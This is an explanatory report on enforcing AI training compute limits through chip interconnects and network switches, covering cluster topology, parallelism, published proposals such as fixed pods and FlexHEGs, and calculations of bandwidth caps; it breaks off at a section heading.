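# Enforcing AI compute limits through network switches and chip interconnects

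## How are AI chips connected, and what does the network limit?

A compute limit is a rule on how much computing power a developer may use to train one AI model. Developers train the most capable models, called frontier models, on very large numbers of specialised chips that must exchange data throughout training. Several researchers have therefore proposed enforcing compute limits through the network that joins the chips. A rule that controls which chips can connect, or how fast they can exchange data, also controls how much computing power a single training run can use. No government appears to enforce a limit of this kind today.

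The idea is one of a wider group of proposals for building checks into AI hardware. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe several, including chips that report their location and chips that stop working without a licence. They treat the links between chips separately because nobody can train a frontier model with current methods unless those links are fast. They estimate that a typical frontier developer needs more than 100,000 NVIDIA H100-type chips. The conference slides *MRC & MSCCL++* also give a figure of over 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, as these chips are usually called) for a single training job.

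### From one chip to another

NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs. Data moving between any two of them travels over NVLink, NVIDIA's own link technology, and crosses one switch. Each rack has nine trays of NVLink switches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A network that joins a small group of chips so tightly that they work almost as one machine is called a scale-up network. NVIDIA's competitor AMD sells a similar rack. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) describes 72 chips, each one switch away from every other, connected by UALoE, a link technology that AMD builds on open Ethernet standards.

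Data for a chip in another rack goes through a network card, or NIC, instead. The card splits the data into packets, writes a destination address on each and sends them into the scale-out network, the slower network that joins many racks into a cluster. Packet switches in this network read the address on each packet and forward it to the right port, using a processor called the switch chip. The packets usually go up through one or two layers of switches and back down to the receiving chip's network card, which places the data in that chip's memory. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) describes the same two routes in NVIDIA's previous generation, Blackwell, where every GPU connects to the switches in its rack and separately has its own network card.

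Most scale-out networks use either InfiniBand or Ethernet. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing, where designers wanted short delays and no lost packets. Ethernet is the standard in offices and data centers, and vendors have adapted it for AI. NVIDIA offers both with the same rack, so a rule that covered only InfiniBand would mostly send buyers to Ethernet.

Switch and card makers state bandwidth in bits per second, while chip makers often use bytes per second and tend to add a link's two directions together. One terabyte per second (TB/s) equals 8 terabits per second (Tb/s). NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s over NVLink and 0.45 TB/s over the network for each Rubin GPU, counting both directions. In one direction, each GPU can therefore send 12 Tb/s within its rack and 1.8 Tb/s beyond it, a ratio of almost seven. Sending a terabyte of data takes two-thirds of a second over NVLink and well over four seconds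 over the network. AMD lists 260 TB/s for its rack of 72 chips, or about 3.6 TB/s each. If that counts both directions, each chip can send about 14.4 Tb/s within the rack, six times its 2.4 Tb/s of scale-out bandwidth.

Older documents give different numbers for the NVIDIA rack. NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet still listed 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per chip and 260 TB/s per rack. NVIDIA has since cut these to 3 and 216 TB/s, as PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, a Hungarian news report, noted in November. The same revision raised the rack's scale-out total from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s, but the network cards do not seem to have become faster. WWT's *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* lists 1.6 Tb/s of network-card bandwidth per GPU and, on each tray of four GPUs, an 800 Gb/s DPU, which is a programmable network card. The DPU adds 0.2 Tb/s per GPU, which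 brings the sum to exactly the 1.8 Tb/s per GPU in the new total, so NVIDIA has probably begun to count it. According to AMD, DPUs serve the front-end network, which carries users' requests and stored data, so they are another route out of the rack. A limit on "the network" has to state whether it covers them.

### What the chips send each other

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure the error in the output, and calculate how a small change to each parameter would alter that error. The resulting values are called the gradient. The chips then shift all the parameters slightly and begin the next step. One chip has neither the memory nor the speed for this, so developers divide the work among many chips, generally using several methods at once.

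Data parallelism divides the text. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works through its own share of the batch, which gives every group a different gradient. The copies must stay identical, so the groups average their gradients before anyone updates a parameter:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

The size of this exchange depends on the number of parameters, not on how much text a group has processed, and the exchange happens once per step. This matters for a limit because a group that works longer between exchanges needs less traffic for the same amount of computing. Low-communication training methods rely on this. The averaging also does not require every chip to contact every other chip. Each chip can receive a running total from one neighbour, add its own values and pass the total to the next. After the total has gone around the ring, every chip can have the sum.

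Tensor parallelism divides single calculations. Most of the work in a model consists of multiplying a large matrix W by a vector x, and two chips can share one such multiplication by splitting the matrix and the vector in half:

Wx = W₁x₁ + W₂x₂

Each chip computes one of the two terms, a partial result, and the chips must add the terms before either can start the model's next layer. This happens in every layer, many times within one training step. AMD describes the traffic as continuous and warns that any weak link slows the whole group to that link's pace, at which point extra GPUs no longer help. Operators therefore keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up network wherever they can.

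In a mixture-of-experts model, layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token (a word or piece of a word). Expert parallelism puts these experts on different chips. For each token, the chips send its activations, the intermediate values computed for it so far, to the chips that hold the chosen experts, which then send back their results. Since any token may need any expert, every chip in the group exchanges data with every other chip. Tom's Hardware reports that the NVLink 6 switch has special circuits to speed up this all-to-all pattern.

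Pipeline parallelism splits a model by layer. One group of chips holds the first layers, the next group holds the following ones, and so on. Each group passes activations forward to the next and, during training, passes the corresponding gradients back. Because this traffic occurs only at the boundaries between groups, pipeline parallelism can use slower links than tensor parallelism, but later groups are idle some of the time while they wait for work.

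A typical large run keeps tensor parallelism, and as much expert parallelism as will fit, inside the rack, and runs pipeline and data parallelism over the scale-out network. All the groups wait for the averaged gradient at the end of each step, so a slow connection between racks delays the entire cluster, not just the racks it links. The network therefore limits how many chips a developer can usefully combine, because past some point added chips spend their time waiting for data.

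Inference, or serving a finished model to users, requires much less communication between groups of chips than training does. The parameters no longer change, so groups don't need to average gradients or keep their copies of the model identical. A group that holds the whole model can answer a request without contacting other groups, and only the user's prompt and the answer have to cross its boundary. Current racks have ample memory to hold a whole model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at one byte per parameter, and the 72 chips in NVIDIA's rack have 20.7 TB of fast memory in total.

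Inference still needs fast links within the group. According to the slides *MRC & MSCCL++*, communication between GPUs takes 10 to 40 percent of inference time. Some operators also split a request across several groups for efficiency, for example by processing the prompt on one group and generating the answer on another, which sends a good deal of intermediate data between them. An operator under a limit could instead keep each request within one group. The gradient exchange in training is much harder to avoid. Proposals for network limits rely on this difference. O'Gara and colleagues expect that a limit on cluster size could restrain high-risk training while leaving inference and smaller training runs working.

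### How switches set the size of a cluster

A single packet switch can connect only as many endpoints as it has ports. To connect more, operators stack switches in layers, forming a network called a fat tree or Clos network. They usually aim for a non-blocking tree, in which any half of the endpoints can send to the other half at full speed at the same time.

In a two-tier tree of switches with k ports each, every lower switch uses k/2 ports for endpoints and k/2 for links to upper switches. Each upper switch uses one port for each lower switch, so the tree can have at most k lower switches and k × k/2 = k²/2 endpoints. With k = 64, the maximum is 2,048 endpoints. *Routing for Large ML Models* (2025) uses this network as its example, with 64 lower and 32 upper switches.

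A third tier of switches multiplies the number of endpoints the network can connect. The operator builds blocks, each with k/2 lower and k/2 middle switches, and the middle switches reserve half their ports for links to the top tier. One block serves k/2 × k/2 = k²/4 endpoints. Each top switch has k ports, so it can join k blocks, for k³/4 endpoints in all.

| Ports per switch | Endpoints, two tiers | Switches needed | Endpoints, three tiers | Switches needed |
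|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,048 | 96 | 65,536 | 5,120 |
| 128 | 8,192 | 192 | 524,288 | 20,480 |
| 144 | 10,368 | 216 | 746,496 | 25,920 |

Switches with the larger port counts are on sale now. The NVIDIA manual for the Quantum-X800 InfiniBand switches describes a model with 144 ports of 800 Gb/s and gives 10,368 as the maximum number of network cards in a two-tier network, which matches the formula. The NVIDIA manual for the Spectrum-6 Ethernet series lists 128 ports of 800 Gb/s. An endpoint here is a connection, so a GPU with two 800 Gb/s connections into the same tree takes up two endpoints, which halves the number of GPUs the tree can connect.

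Every tier of the network uses the same model of switch, which complicates efforts to control cluster size through switch sales. NVIDIA, for example, markets the Spectrum-6 series for the bottom, middle and top tiers. A buyer who orders 128-port switches for a cluster of 8,192 endpoints could build one of 524,288 by buying more of the same switches. The extra tier is not very expensive per endpoint, because it raises the number of switches per endpoint from 3/k to 5/k, where k is the number of ports on each switch. The number of switches a buyer orders is therefore a much better guide to cluster size than the model, which reveals almost nothing about it.

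A ceiling on the number of ports per switch would not help much either. Switches with only 32 ports can connect 8,192 endpoints in three tiers and 131,072 in four. Operators can also increase the number of ports by splitting a fast port into several slower ones. A switch that offers 64 ports at 800 Gb/s can instead offer 512 at 100 Gb/s. Two tiers of 512-port switches can connect about 131,000 endpoints (512²/2), enough for a cluster that would otherwise need three or four tiers. To keep its full speed, each GPU connects to several such networks in parallel. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking Using MRC and SRv6* reports that OpenAI and Microsoft already use this design in their largest training clusters and have trained frontier models on them.

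Operators can also connect more endpoints by accepting less bandwidth for each. If each lower switch has 128 ports and uses 96 for endpoints and 32 for upward links, two tiers reach 12,288 endpoints instead of 8,192, but each endpoint gets a third of its full bandwidth when all send upward at once. Some clusters have no packet switches between groups, so these port calculations don't apply to them.

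### Chips, bandwidth or peers

A network limit can restrict how many chips are in a cluster, how much bandwidth connects groups of chips, or which chips may exchange data. These three limits have different hardware requirements, though people often call all of them "cluster-size limits".

A regulator would most like to limit the number of chips in a cluster, because that number directly affects how much computing power a run can use, but it is hard for networking equipment to measure. O'Gara and colleagues point out that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them, so no single device can count all the chips in a cluster. Management software can, but it is controlled by the operator, who is subject to the limit. It is also unclear what counts as one cluster. Nearly every data center is connected to every other through the internet, and two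 halls of 10,000 chips joined by a low-bandwidth link could count as one cluster or two. A limit on the number of chips therefore has to include a bandwidth threshold above which chips count as connected.

A bandwidth cap, which limits how much data per second may enter or leave a chip or a group of chips, avoids the counting because a port can enforce a maximum speed regardless of what is at the other end of the cable. However, the cap has to cover every route out, including the DPU and the path through the server's ordinary processor, which O'Gara and colleagues identify as a possible way around direct links between chips. The cap also works only indirectly, because an operator can still join any number of capped groups into one training run. It slows that run by an amount that depends on how much data the training method needs to send.

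A peer limit restricts which other chips, or how many, a chip may exchange data with. In the version O'Gara and colleagues sketch, each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. Approved chips can work together at full speed. A cap on the number of peers per chip is a weak limit, because chips arranged in the ring described above need only two permitted neighbours each to average gradients across a cluster of any size. Limiting the cluster's size requires a closed list of approved chips, none of which may exchange data with a chip outside the list. Closed lists are awkward to maintain, since chips in large clusters fail regularly and someone has to authorise each replacement.

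## What limits on AI chip networking have been proposed?

The first proposals came out of US export controls. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs those controls, tightened its rules on selling advanced AI chips to China. It also asked the public for technical ways to keep the restricted chips from "being used in conjunction with large numbers of other such items" to train dangerous models (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

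### A closed pod for exported chips

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the Fixed Set. Each chip would belong to a pod whose members are chosen in advance. Chips in the same pod could exchange data at full speed, but their links to all other chips would be very slow. An ordinary export control denies a chip to everyone in the target country, including people who want it for harmless research. A Fixed Set would let the US sell those people powerful chips that work well for inference and small training runs but are hard to combine into a frontier cluster.

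Pods would be small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives 128 chips as an example. The computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run, so a run that takes 100,000 chips three months would take 128 of the same chips almost 200 years. An operator could avoid that wait only by combining many pods, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how slow the links between pods are.

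According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses limiting traffic outside the pod to less than 1 GB/s, an idea that goes back to the BIS request. One GB/s is 8 Gb/s, or 0.5% of the 1.6 Tb/s that an NVIDIA Rubin GPU can send beyond its rack through its network cards. A 1 GB/s cap on each chip, rather than on the pod as a whole, would let a pod of 128 chips send out 128 GB/s.

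### Compute caps

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described a very similar mechanism as a general tool for regulators. If training runs above a certain size seemed dangerous, a regulator could enforce a "compute cap" by requiring chips that communicate at full speed only within a pre-authorised group of chips. This would be a narrower restriction than denying people chips altogether. Because the limit would be built into the hardware, a smuggled chip would still be hard to combine with others.

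The name is a little misleading, since the limit caps how fast an operator can train, not the total computing power a run uses. Sastry and colleagues call the method blunt and worry that it could accidentally affect other workloads. Consumer chips are easy to exempt because gamers gain nothing from connecting thousands of GPUs, but scientific computing is harder to exempt because climate and molecular simulations also run on large clusters. Sastry and colleagues describe all such hardware enforcement as highly speculative and offer the cap as a direction for research.

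### An exemption for small clusters

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), proposes a cluster-size limit as a way to protect chip owners from regulation. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a secure processor sealed with an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it can inspect, encrypt or block whatever enters and leaves. It is meant for governments that want to hold one another to an agreement on AI. Most of the rules the report considers require operators to describe their workloads in a form that the secure processor can check, which would be a heavy burden on someone with a few dozen chips, so chips that can only work in small clusters could be exempt from every other rule.

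Under this limit, a chip would by default communicate with all other chips at very low bandwidth. A user who wants a cluster asks a set of chips to form one. The chips check that they all have the same list of members, add up their computing speeds, and reject the request if the total exceeds a threshold. Once the cluster forms, its members exchange data freely with each other but very slowly with everything else. Because the threshold applies to total computing speed rather than the number of chips, it would not loosen automatically as chips improve.

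Petrie and colleagues suggest averaging the outside bandwidth over several days, so that a user can quickly load data at the start of a job and remove the results at the end. They would also allow fast backups, encrypted so that only the same cluster can read them, and lift the limit for workloads that a regulator has signed, such as inference on a model known to be safe. However, averaging could also allow the occasional bursts of data that low-communication training sends. The rule would also have to restrict how often chips change clusters, or require their memory to be erased when they do, because chips could otherwise carry training results between clusters.

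The exemption also has a political purpose. FlexHEG chips might stop working unless their owners regularly install new rules approved by a quorum of governments or other parties. Owners could reasonably fear that these rules would become more and more intrusive. Petrie and colleagues propose that every chip permanently allow a return to a minimal set of rules, which might contain only the cluster-size limit.

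The proposal describes two ways to choose the threshold. A regulator who considers models dangerous above a certain amount of training compute could set it low enough that nobody could feasibly reach that amount by combining exempt clusters. The regulator would need to estimate how much the slow links between clusters would delay such a run, and leave a margin for algorithms that need less compute each year. Alternatively, the regulator could base the threshold on the unrestricted chips already in the world. If anyone can build a cluster of a given speed from those, a stricter limit on new chips achieves little. This matters more each year that chips are sold without limits.

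Petrie and colleagues also describe a loophole for mixture-of-experts models, which they treat as collections of networks with little communication between them. A chip could not tell that it was training one expert in a much larger system. Their description does not fit the usual mixture-of-experts model, which needs constant all-to-all communication that slow links would badly hamper. But the loophole exists for systems in which each cluster trains a separate network alone and a router later decides which network answers a request. They expect that smaller experts would limit how capable such a system could become.

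### Fixed pods and adjustable caps

By 2025, O'Gara and colleagues considered the two main designs to be the fixed pod and a cap that a regulator can change after the sale.

In the fixed pod described by O'Gara and colleagues, each chip has a hardware root of trust, a component whose keys and first instructions the owner cannot alter. The chip uses it to check for modified firmware or extra chips in the pod, and disables itself if it finds either. The adjustable cap replaces the permanent membership list with a limit on how many chips may connect, or how much total bandwidth they may use. The regulator sets this limit according to what each owner has permission to do. The chips check the setting periodically and cut connections if the regulator has lowered it. A manufacturer could then sell the same chip to a licensed frontier developer and to a small company, and the regulator could tighten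 the limit years later. However, an attacker who forges the regulator's instructions can raise the cap. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can make this remote adjustment secure.

Both designs are vulnerable to data-parallel training, in which a pod can average its gradients internally and then exchange only one combined gradient with the other pods. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry this traffic between clusters that are supposed to be separate. If one device per pod had enough bandwidth, an attacker with 100,000 chips in pods of 128 would have to break into about 780 chips. Metering the computation on each chip would force the attacker to break into nearly all 100,000.

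### Built into the chip or added in the data center

The limits so far mostly depend on new or modified chips. Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a similar limit for chips already in use, imposed through the equipment that connects them. Their proposal is meant for an agreement between states such as the US and China, where each side wants proof that the other is not secretly training a large model. A data center could group its chips into pods, with fast links inside each pod and only slow links between pods. Inspectors could check the cabling without seeing any code, data or model weights.

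Scher and Thiergart describe a network device with a physical switch that has a slow and a fast position, and a security camera can see which one is in use. The slow position lets through the text that users send and receive, but far too little data for ordinary training. Loading a large model at that speed could take months, so the operator would be allowed to use the fast position perhaps once every 48 hours. These periods have to be rare and short because an operator could also use them to exchange training updates. Scher and Thiergart also consider enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shield that blocks radio signals, in case someone hides a wireless link inside.

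| | Built into the chip | Added through networking equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Development time (Scher and Thiergart) | 3–5 years | 1–2 years |
| Chips covered | New chips only | Chips already in use |
| Permanence | The life of the chip, if nobody defeats the protection | As long as the equipment stays in place |
| Reversal | Difficult, unless the chip accepts authorised changes | Easy: change the switch position or the cables |
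| Physical access for the verifier | Little, if the chip resists tampering | Inspections and cameras |

Chip-level limits would lag behind limits in networking equipment by more than the development times suggest. A chip-level limit does little until restricted chips make up most of the world's supply, while networking equipment can be changed one data center at a time. For on-chip mechanisms in general, Ansari cites a CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

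States may be more willing to sign an agreement if its networking limit is easy to reverse, and they could relax the limit if large training runs became safe. But a government that changed its mind could also restore a full cluster quickly. Scher and Thiergart compare this to the US withdrawal from the nuclear deal with Iran, and conclude that a limit meant to last for decades needs something more permanent than networking equipment. They add that chip-level limits would also be hard to maintain for that long, because a determined state could build its own unrestricted chips.

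The data-center version would also have drawbacks for users. A link slow enough to stop training might also stop a model from delivering images or video, so some pods might have to handle only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest that very small pods, such as those with four chips, could also prevent inference on the largest models. This has become less likely as chip memory has grown. In 2024 a server with eight H100s could not hold Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, at its usual 16-bit precision. Four of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs together have about 1.15 TB of fast memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each.

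FlexHEGs do not fit neatly into either column. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop one version in under two years and attach it to existing chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a follow-up to the interim report, argued that the design would be most useful if it were deployable by 2027. That date is close, and in April 2026 Ansari still classed FlexHEGs as needing research and development.

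### How feasible are the proposals?

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of limits through networking equipment as high and that of limits built into chips as medium. Ansari is more pessimistic about chip-level limits, rating them "speculative", the lowest of four ratings, which means nobody has shown a clear way to build them. Ansari rates limits on cluster size through outside infrastructure as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

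Part of the disagreement arises because Ansari takes the more cautious view wherever sources differ. The lowest rating still seems too harsh, because Ansari rates FlexHEGs one level higher even though a working FlexHEG could enforce a chip-level limit as one of its simpler rules. All these ratings are informed judgments, and none is based on a working prototype of a cluster-size limit.

A more serious doubt is whether the limits would stay useful. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want to give governments a "pause button" for large training runs. A tool that could be ready soon would suit that aim, but they expect fixed sets to lose much of their value. They cite Google DeepMind research in which training across separate groups of chips needed about a hundred times less bandwidth than before, with similar results. They would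 use network limits only together with measures that track or cap total computing power over time.

A hundredfold saving in bandwidth could defeat a loose cap, but a regulator who expects the saving can set a lower cap, which would restrict ordinary users more. Scher and Thiergart think that training will probably continue to need much more bandwidth between pods than text inference does, so a cap could be set between the two. They are less confident that training will keep its present form. If developers came to use most of their computing power to generate synthetic training data, most of the work would be inference, and a network limit would barely slow it.

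There is no agreed number for the cap. Ansari writes that no published quantitative analysis shows what bandwidth would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. This is right about scientific computing, but Scher and Thiergart had already published a tentative calculation for AI training and inference in 2024. They calculated a cap of 1 Mb/s in each direction for a pod of 128 chips and stressed that the figure was only illustrative. The 1 GB/s limit that CNAS discusses is 8,000 times higher, or about a million times higher if it applies to each chip separately.

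## How low must a bandwidth cap be to stop frontier training?

Scher and Thiergart calculated a cap of 1 Mb/s, which is meant to leave a pod enough bandwidth to answer users but too little to train a model jointly with other pods. A second published calculation with the same aim gives a cap of 1 Gb/s, a thousand times as much, for a pod of 72 chips. The key quantity in both is the slowdown factor, or how many times longer a training run takes under the cap than on the same chips without one.

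### A cap of 1 Mb/s

Scher and Thiergart use the detailed figures Meta published about Llama 3.1 405B. For most of the training run, each copy of the model occupied 128 H100s, so they set the pod size at 128 chips. In each training step, a pod processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 131,000 tokens, in roughly 6.2 seconds.

At 2 bytes per parameter, Llama's gradient takes up about 810 GB. With ordinary data parallelism, a pod sends and receives this much in every step, so it needs

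810 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction.

Inference needs far less. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 prompt tokens per second, which makes 40,000 for a pod of 128. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them:

40,000 tokens/s × 17 bits / 8 ≈ 85 KB/s.

Models write more slowly than they read. Answers would leave the pod at only about 17 KB/s.

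Training traffic is therefore about 1.5 million times inference traffic, but an operator could close most of that gap by economizing on bandwidth. From published work on low-communication training, Scher and Thiergart estimate that pods could send 100 times less data per exchange and exchange it 100 times less often. Each pod would then send about 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s, which is about 150 times the inference traffic. They want to slow this run roughly a hundredfold, which gives a cap of 125 KB/s, or 1 Mb/s, in each direction. Each exchange would then take 18 hours, compared with ten minutes for the computing between exchanges. Inference would still fit, because the cap is about 1.5 times inference traffic.

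Multiplying the two hundredfold savings is a guess, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge, because researchers had mostly tested them separately and on smaller models.

They also check pipeline parallelism, in which pods pass activations to one another instead of gradients. An operator might claim that 128 pods are serving users while secretly using them to train one model 128 times as deep as Llama. Even with an unusually narrow design, each token would require sending 5,000 16-bit activations across every boundary between pods. A 1 Mb/s link can carry 12.5 such tokens per second. With hundredfold compression, it could carry 1,250 per second, still about 2,000 times slower than the rate at which Meta trained Llama.

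The 1 Mb/s cap would still slow a pipeline run, but much less than that comparison suggests. A model 128 times Llama's size needs about 128 times as much computation per token, so the same chips would process only about 20,000 tokens per second even without a cap. The calculation also leaves out the gradients that travel back through the pipeline, which halve the capped rate to 625 tokens per second. The slowdown factor is then about 33 with hundredfold compression, or 3,300 without compression. Hundredfold compression is no longer far-fetched. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) compressed activations by up to that much during training, though only in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

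### Loading the model

Loading Llama onto a pod at 1 Mb/s would take 75 days, which is why Scher and Thiergart's proposal includes occasional fast periods. A 400 Gb/s link can carry the whole model in about 16 seconds, but that transfer moves almost 40 times as much data as the cap allows in 48 hours. If a fast period allowed traffic in both directions, pods could swap a complete, uncompressed set of training updates.

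A one-way fast period would be safer, because loading a model only requires data to enter the pod, while joint training also requires each pod to send its results out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, suggest first sending the model to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check that the operator may load it and then pass it on. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a similar fast channel that accepts only models on an approved list. Either arrangement would make updating a model more cumbersome, and someone would have to decide which models to approve.

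### A cap of 1 Gb/s with random routing

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design for verifying a pause or slowdown in AI development, proposes a much looser cap. Its pod is one Blackwell-generation NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack, which may send and receive 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s), averaged over a minute. Lucid sizes the pod to serve a mixture-of-experts model with 6 trillion parameters, its estimate for a current frontier model. The aim is to stop anyone from training a model ten times that size.

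The design also includes a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod. Pods cannot contact one another directly. An operator could still hide training data inside requests, but could not choose which pod receives it.

An AI research tool based on Anthropic's Claude generated the appendix with Lucid's calculations, but the arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand. Nobody has yet built the design or tried to defeat it, although Lucid is working on a prototype.

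It begins with memory. Training takes more memory than inference because the chips must store gradients and the optimizer's running statistics as well as the parameters. Lucid assumes 8 bytes per parameter in total, which is low and so favours the operator. A model with 60 trillion parameters then needs 480 TB. One rack has 13.5 TB of memory on its GPUs, or 30.5 TB including the memory of its ordinary processors, so a single copy of the model has to spread over at least 16 racks. Lucid assumes that the operator would arrange them as a pipeline, with each rack holding one stage of the model. The slowdown factor I is then at least

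I ≥ τ₀ · 2(S−1) · b / (f · β)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| τ₀ | Training tokens per second per pod, without a cap | 12,000 |
| S | Stages in the pipeline | 16 |
| b | Bytes per token at each boundary between stages | 32,768 |
| f | Fraction of pods that can use a given message | 30.5/480, about 1/16 |
| β | The cap, in bytes per second | 125 million |

Each token crosses the S−1 boundaries between stages twice, once forward and once back, which explains the factor 2(S−1). At each crossing it consists of 16,384 values of 2 bytes. The top of the formula is therefore the incoming bandwidth each pod would need to train at full speed:

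12,000 × 30 × 32,768 ≈ 11.8 GB/s.

The denominator of the slowdown factor is the useful bandwidth. The router picks pods without regard to which stage they hold, so activations for the seventh stage may go to a pod that holds the third and can't use them. If one pod in 16 holds the right stage, the operator has to send each message 16 times on average to reach one, and the failed attempts use up other pods' allowance. This reduces the 125 MB/s cap to about 7.9 MB/s of useful traffic. Dividing b, which is 11.8 GB/s, by 7.9 MB/s gives a slowdown factor of about 1,500. If the operator can compress activations fourfold, b falls to a quarter and the slowdown factor to about 370.

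These are lower bounds under the appendix's assumptions that the operator coordinates flawlessly and has no idle time. If the operator could use only the memory on the GPUs, the model would need 36 stages and the slowdown factor would rise to about 7,800. An operator can offset part of the slowdown by adding racks, since each has its own bandwidth. In Lucid's example, a training run would take about 440 racks three months without a cap. At a slowdown factor of 370, it would take 10,000 racks (720,000 GPUs) about four years.

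Some inputs are less conservative than they look. The value of τ₀ assumes that the rack can reach 720 PFLOP/s (720 million billion operations per second) at 8-bit precision and that training uses 40% of this. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the same rack at 162 PFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and going from 16 to 8 bits normally only doubles the speed. NVIDIA's 720 figure includes the speedup from a shortcut for matrices in which half the values are zero, and large training runs rarely use this shortcut. Without it, Lucid's results halve to about 750 and 185.

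Compression matters more. Lucid considers eightfold compression speculative at this scale. Ramasinghe and colleagues achieved hundredfold compression in small models. If that also worked for a model of 60 trillion parameters, the factor of 1,500 would drop to 15.

Random routing can also fail if the operator decides which pods sit behind which router. The operator could put only pods with the seventh stage behind one router, only pods with the eighth behind another, and so on. Every message would then reach a suitable pod, f would rise to 1, and the slowdown factor would fall to about 94, or about 25 with fourfold compression. Lucid recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them from time to time. To restore the old arrangement after each reshuffle, an operator would have to move 14 to 30 TB into each pod at the capped bandwidth, which takes 30 to 70 hours.

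Random routing would also burden honest operators. A server normally keeps its intermediate results for text it has already processed in a prefix cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation with every new message. *TraceLab* (2026) found that coding agents get about 96% of their prompt tokens from this cache. With a hundred or more pods behind a router, the next message in a conversation would almost never reach the pod that holds its cache, so pods would have to process roughly 23 times as many prompt tokens for the same work. Lucid includes the extra text in its bandwidth estimate but leaves the effect on performance for further research. For coding agents, which have become a large part of AI use, the extra processing could well be a bigger burden than the bandwidth cap itself.

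### Why the caps differ a thousandfold

Each calculation starts from the traffic that a busy pod needs for inference, and Lucid assumes far more of it.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per second per pod | 40,000 | 450,000 |
| Bytes per token | 2.1 | 4 |
| Text alone | 85 KB/s | 1.8 MB/s |
| Text with encryption, formatting and retries | – | 5–6 MB/s |
| Many images among the prompts | – | 30–60 MB/s |
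| Cap | 125 KB/s | 125 MB/s |

Lucid's pod is faster and its model activates only some of its parameters for each token, so the pod processes about 11 times as many tokens per second. Lucid also counts the text as ordinary characters, with a generous allowance for overhead. Including images multiplies the total by about ten.

Recent measurements suggest that 1 Mb/s is too low for current inference, at least without compression. Scher and Thiergart's figures imply about 312 tokens per second for each H100. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a peak of 1,376, or about 3 Mb/s for 128 chips at 17 bits per token. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens per second on a server with eight H100s, so a pod of 16 such servers, all processing prompts, would take in about 14 Mb/s. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek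 R1 on B300* reports a peak of 15,868 tokens per second per chip on NVIDIA's newer B300, or about 19 Mb/s for 72 chips. DeepSeek's models do far less computation per token than Llama 405B, which explains much of the difference, but operators serve many models like DeepSeek's.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a cap of 1 to 10 Mb/s. They estimate that a 72-GPU pod serving DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1.4 MB/s, or 11 Mb/s, so even a 10 Mb/s cap would be slightly too low for it.

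*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* gives a much lower estimate, dividing the 480 trillion tokens that Google processed each month by Google's estimated stock of chips. The result is about 20 KB/s for a rack equivalent to 100 H100s, and the essay suggests a cap of 100 KB/s. But the average covers all of Google's chips, including those used for training or other work, so it is a poor guide to the bandwidth of a rack that serves users at full capacity.

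The second reason for the difference is that the proposals target models of different sizes. Scher and Thiergart want to stop Llama, which fits in one of their pods. Each pod can train its own copy and exchange updates only occasionally, so the 13.1 MB/s run sends about 620 bytes out of a pod for every token it processes. Lucid's 60-trillion-parameter model has to send data across pod boundaries while it processes each token. The 30 crossings move almost 1 MB per token, about 1,600 times as much. The larger model also does ten times as much computation per token, so it sends about 160 times as much traffic for the same amount of computing. A loose cap can therefore slow the large model severely and barely affect the small one.

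Random routing accounts for the rest because it multiplies the slowdown factor by 16. Without random routing, Lucid would need a cap of about 62 Mb/s to get the same result.

### Models that fit in one pod

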